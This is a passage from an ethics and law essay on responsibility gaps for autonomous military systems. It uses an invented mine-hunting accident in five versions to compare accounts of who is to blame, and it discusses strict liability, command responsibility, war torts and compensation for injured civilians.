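A narrower signature avoids some of these problems. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes the responsibility advisor in Arkin's design in more detail. The operator has to read an explanation of each rule that obliges the robot to use lethal force and tick it off. She also confirms when she was trained and whether any of the robot's prohibitions have changed since. If she overrides a moral limit, she has to accept responsibility for that separately. The people who write the rules of engagement and the people who translate them into a form the machine can use are responsible for their own work.

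Champagne and Tonkens object that this proposal avoids Sparrow's puzzle by taking away the robot's freedom. That may be a fault to a philosopher, but a navy does not need a mine-hunting vehicle that can choose its own goals. The navy should restrict the vehicle if doing so means that someone can be held responsible for what it does.

### Tracking reasons and tracing actions to a person

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control, both adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

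The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We test for this by asking what the system would do if circumstances were different, for example whether the vehicle would hold its charge if a boat were nearby and go ahead if there were none.

A system can produce good results and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, the mine-hunting vehicle responds to engine noise, while the planner wants caution because of the people on board.

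Designers can improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly can have its own lane. In the mine hunt, the navy can close the channel to fishing boats, which may protect their crews better than another year of work on the microphone.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be able to see that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Philosophers illustrate tracing with a drunk driver who may be too drunk to control the car when he hits someone, but whose responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. Responsibility for a mine hunt can likewise trace back to decisions made before launch.

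Their example of a gap in responsibility is realistic. The programmers know the machine's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders know that these decisions are theirs, but overrate the machine because they were poorly trained. Everyone acts in good faith, but nobody both understands the machine and expects to answer for its use. A briefing could close this gap, but not Sparrow's.

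Albrecht and colleagues want a person close to each of the machine's decisions, but under the tracing condition that person can be far away in space and time. Tracing requires at least one responsible person but provides no way to divide responsibility among five. Nor does it make a mission acceptable. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon that can't obey the law of war is plainly guilty, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that she may meet both conditions and so have full control, since the weapon does what she wants and she knows what it will do.

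### Liability for what nobody foresaw

In 2017, Brutzman and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, who developed mission orders with three exits, wrote that legal or moral liability assumes people were in a position to foresee the outcome. But they also wrote that anyone who deploys a potentially lethal unmanned system is liable for what it then does, "even if unforeseen".

The two claims are consistent if "unforeseen" covers only what the commander could have foreseen but didn't. A commander who never thought about drifting boats didn't foresee the injury, although any local fisherman could have warned her. The claims conflict if she is also liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

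Strict liability may seem to remove the conflict, because it makes people pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were at fault. American courts apply it to blasting with explosives, for instance, because blasting remains dangerous even when people do it carefully. Under this rule, people can owe compensation for harm they could not have foreseen without being blamed for it.

This works only for compensation. The group explicitly included moral liability, but a commander does no wrong by failing to foresee the unforeseeable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that legal blame without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court. The group compares its claim to vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's negligence even if the employer was not negligent. This suggests that the most sensible reading of the claim is that the navy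 should pay for unforeseen harm and the commander should answer for what she could have foreseen.

Strict liability would also give the navy a reason to keep reducing the risk of injury. Suppose it had to pay $500,000 for each injury. With 36 detonations per mission and a 1 in 500 chance of injury from each, the expected cost is $36,000 per mission. If a second trip with a camera would halve the risk, the navy would save $18,000 per mission. Under a rule based on fault, a navy that had already taken reasonable care would pay nothing, so the camera would save it no money.

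### One accident in five versions

In every version of this invented accident, the vehicle places a charge on an old pipe beside a fishing boat, and the explosion injures a fisherman.

- **Untested seabed:** The designers tested the vehicle only over sand but gave the navy a single error rate for all seabeds. The planner sent it over mud without asking about the tests.
- **Ignored limit:** The designers warned that the vehicle can't detect boats with their engines off. The commander read the warning and sent the vehicle among drifting boats anyway, with its charges live.
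- **Chosen threshold:** The commander saw accurate error rates, including a small risk to boats, and chose a threshold that the navy's policy allowed. The accident was one of the errors that she had accepted.
- **Late arrival:** A patrol found the closed channel empty just before launch. Five hours later, a boat with a dead engine drifted in.
- **Unnoticed default:** A developer lowered the threshold to 10% for a test and forgot to change it back. The planner and the commander each assumed that the other had checked it. The software gave the pipe a 15% chance of being a mine, so the vehicle would have left it alone at the 25% that the commander wanted.

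The table shows who is responsible under each account. None of the authors discusses a mine hunt, so the entries are inferences. They assume that the vehicle doesn't learn during the mission.

| Account | Untested seabed | Ignored limit | Chosen threshold | Late arrival | Unnoticed default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matthias | Designers | Commander | Commander | Nobody | Designers |
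| Sparrow | Designers | Commander | Commander | Commander, or nobody if it was a pure accident | Designers |
| Schulzke | Designers and planner | Commander | Commander and policymakers | Planner and commander | Designers, planner and commander |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Official who signed | Official who signed | Official who signed | Official who signed | Official who signed |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Designers, or a gap | Commander | Commander | Commander, if she knew the vehicle couldn't detect the boat | Whoever could have checked, or a gap |
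| Naval Postgraduate School group | Commander, and designers for the flaw | Commander | Commander | Commander | Commander, and designers for the flaw |

The case in which she ignored the limit is the easiest to judge. She is to blame because she knew about the danger and could have left the charges on board. The official in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal may also have to answer for the harm, but that doesn't excuse her.

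The untested seabed may have left a responsibility gap of the kind Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, because the designers left the decision to the navy and the planner overrated the vehicle. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that designers must let users check whether a system suits their task. The designers broke that duty by hiding where the error rate came from, so they deserve most of the blame. How much the planner deserves depends on whether a competent planner would have asked about mud.

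The commander has to answer for the risk she accepted with the chosen threshold, and so do the people who wrote the policy. If the policy was sound and she applied it carefully, nobody is to blame for the injury. The fisherman can still get an explanation, because somebody knows exactly why the vehicle fired at that probability.

The late arrival is similar. At the earlier rate of one stray boat every 200 hours, the chance of an arrival within five hours is about 2.5%. The planner must be able to show that she worked out this risk and why she found it acceptable. If she never considered it, she was careless even though the risk was small.

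The problem of many hands is most harmful when a default goes unnoticed. The developer made the original mistake, and the planner and the commander could each have caught it in a minute, so all three deserve some blame. Schulzke's approach is the most useful here because it focuses the inquiry on each person's task.

The fisherman's injuries are the same in all five versions, so it would be strange to compensate him only in those where someone was at fault.

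### Whom people blame

Judges, investigators and voters don't necessarily follow any of these accounts. In a 2024 study, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's example. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

In a 2019 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, participants read about a possible missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. More than 80% of those willing to judge the case said that the strike should go ahead, whether a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system was deciding. But they blamed humans and machines differently for the same choice. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command that can justify the pilot's decision, and don't readily see a machine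 that way.

Edmond Awad and colleagues found a different pattern in research on cars. They told participants about fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control. Participants mainly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. This is closer to what we would expect from Elish's crumple zone.

The results may differ because in the car studies, a human made a visible error at the time of the crash, while Sparrow's officer had only given an order beforehand. If so, people may be too lenient with planners and commanders whose machines lose contact. That is a guess, since these studies used short written stories and didn't test decisions spread over design, planning and launch. An inquiry can easily guard against this by refusing to accept "the vehicle misclassified the object" as a final answer, since blaming the vehicle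 gives the fisherman neither an explanation nor compensation.

### War crimes and command responsibility

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that using AI in value judgements could create a gap between legal and moral responsibility. The two already differ in criminal law because of intent. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person generally commits a crime only if she meant to bring about the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who accepts a 1 in 500 risk of injuring someone neither means to injure anyone nor knows that an injury will follow.

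Even ignoring the limit would probably not be a war crime by this standard, although the commander behaved badly. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was somewhat stricter, treating recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National military law goes further. American service members, for example, can be court-martialed for neglecting their duties, which is a much more likely charge for the commander and perhaps for the planner who never checked the threshold.

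Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, according to Rethinking SLIC, a legal website, because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. A machine can't form a guilty intention, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

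Prosecutors don't need the doctrine of command responsibility when a commander sends out a machine in order to kill civilians. They can charge her directly, just as if she had fired a gun. Careless commanders are harder to prosecute. The doctrine's "should have known" standard would fit their conduct, but it applies to crimes by people under their command, not to equipment failures.

### Who pays the fisherman

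A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a claim against it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the law of war must pay compensation where the case demands it. This could help the fisherman in the case of the ignored limit, if sending the vehicle among drifting boats broke the duty to take precautions. It helps him much less in the cases of the chosen threshold and the late arrival, where the navy may have broken no rule. He also usually needs his own government to take up his claim.

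States sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. That money came from a political settlement between two governments, and a fisherman with a broken boat is unlikely to get one.

In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so criminal law can't deal with them. She proposed that states should be liable for these "war torts", much as companies are liable in civil law for industrial accidents. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts of war, whether or not an autonomous weapon was involved.

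The broader version is better because it would cover the fisherman in all five versions of the accident. A rule limited to autonomous weapons could also encourage a navy to use a less accurate ordinary weapon to avoid paying. The main obstacle is political, since states would have to agree to pay for harm that the law currently lets them cause without paying. They would also need a court or commission to decide which explosions their weapons caused.

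Suing the manufacturer is difficult, at least in the United States. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government of dangers only the supplier knew about. The last condition rewards the kind of disclosure a good handover document contains. Its flaw is that a supplier can't warn of dangers it never looked for. In the untested seabed version, the supplier knew it had tested only over sand and said nothing, so it would probably lose this protection.

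The fisherman could still lose his case. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the Vincennes' combat system, and in 1992 an American appeals court dismissed their claims because the deaths arose from combat. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the American military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but that liability hardly exists in war. The navy can therefore recover money for a faulty vehicle even if the person the vehicle injured gets nothing.

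### The enforcement gap in treaty proposals

In November 2026, just before the UN review conference, Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued that the UN experts' text wouldn't close this gap for machines that nobody can observe. The text covers human control before and during use. Once an enemy jams a drone, however, the only human control left is what people did before launch, when they chose a type of target without seeing the actual one. He expects that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if the machine kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He also objects that the text places no duties on the companies that build these systems, and he wants binding obligations for states and liability for companies.

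He is right about prosecution, since his conclusion follows from the rules on intent. He is less convincing when he suggests that operators could escape responsibility because they never saw the target. They chose the target category, the area and the time, and the law requires them to verify targets as far as feasible before an attack. If they couldn't verify anything, an investigator can ask why they launched.

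Making that earlier decision punishable in itself would help. A treaty could require states to punish anyone who knowingly launches an armed machine outside its approved operating conditions, or who switches off its recorder. A prosecutor would then have to prove what the commander knew at launch, which the navy's records can show, and wouldn't need to prove that she intended a particular death.

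Company liability needs more care than Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives it in a short article. A supplier that clearly disclosed a limit shouldn't have to pay for harm caused by a commander ignoring it. The state could compensate the victim first, then recover the money from any supplier that had hidden a defect, so the fisherman wouldn't have to wait while the navy and its contractor argued over who was at fault.
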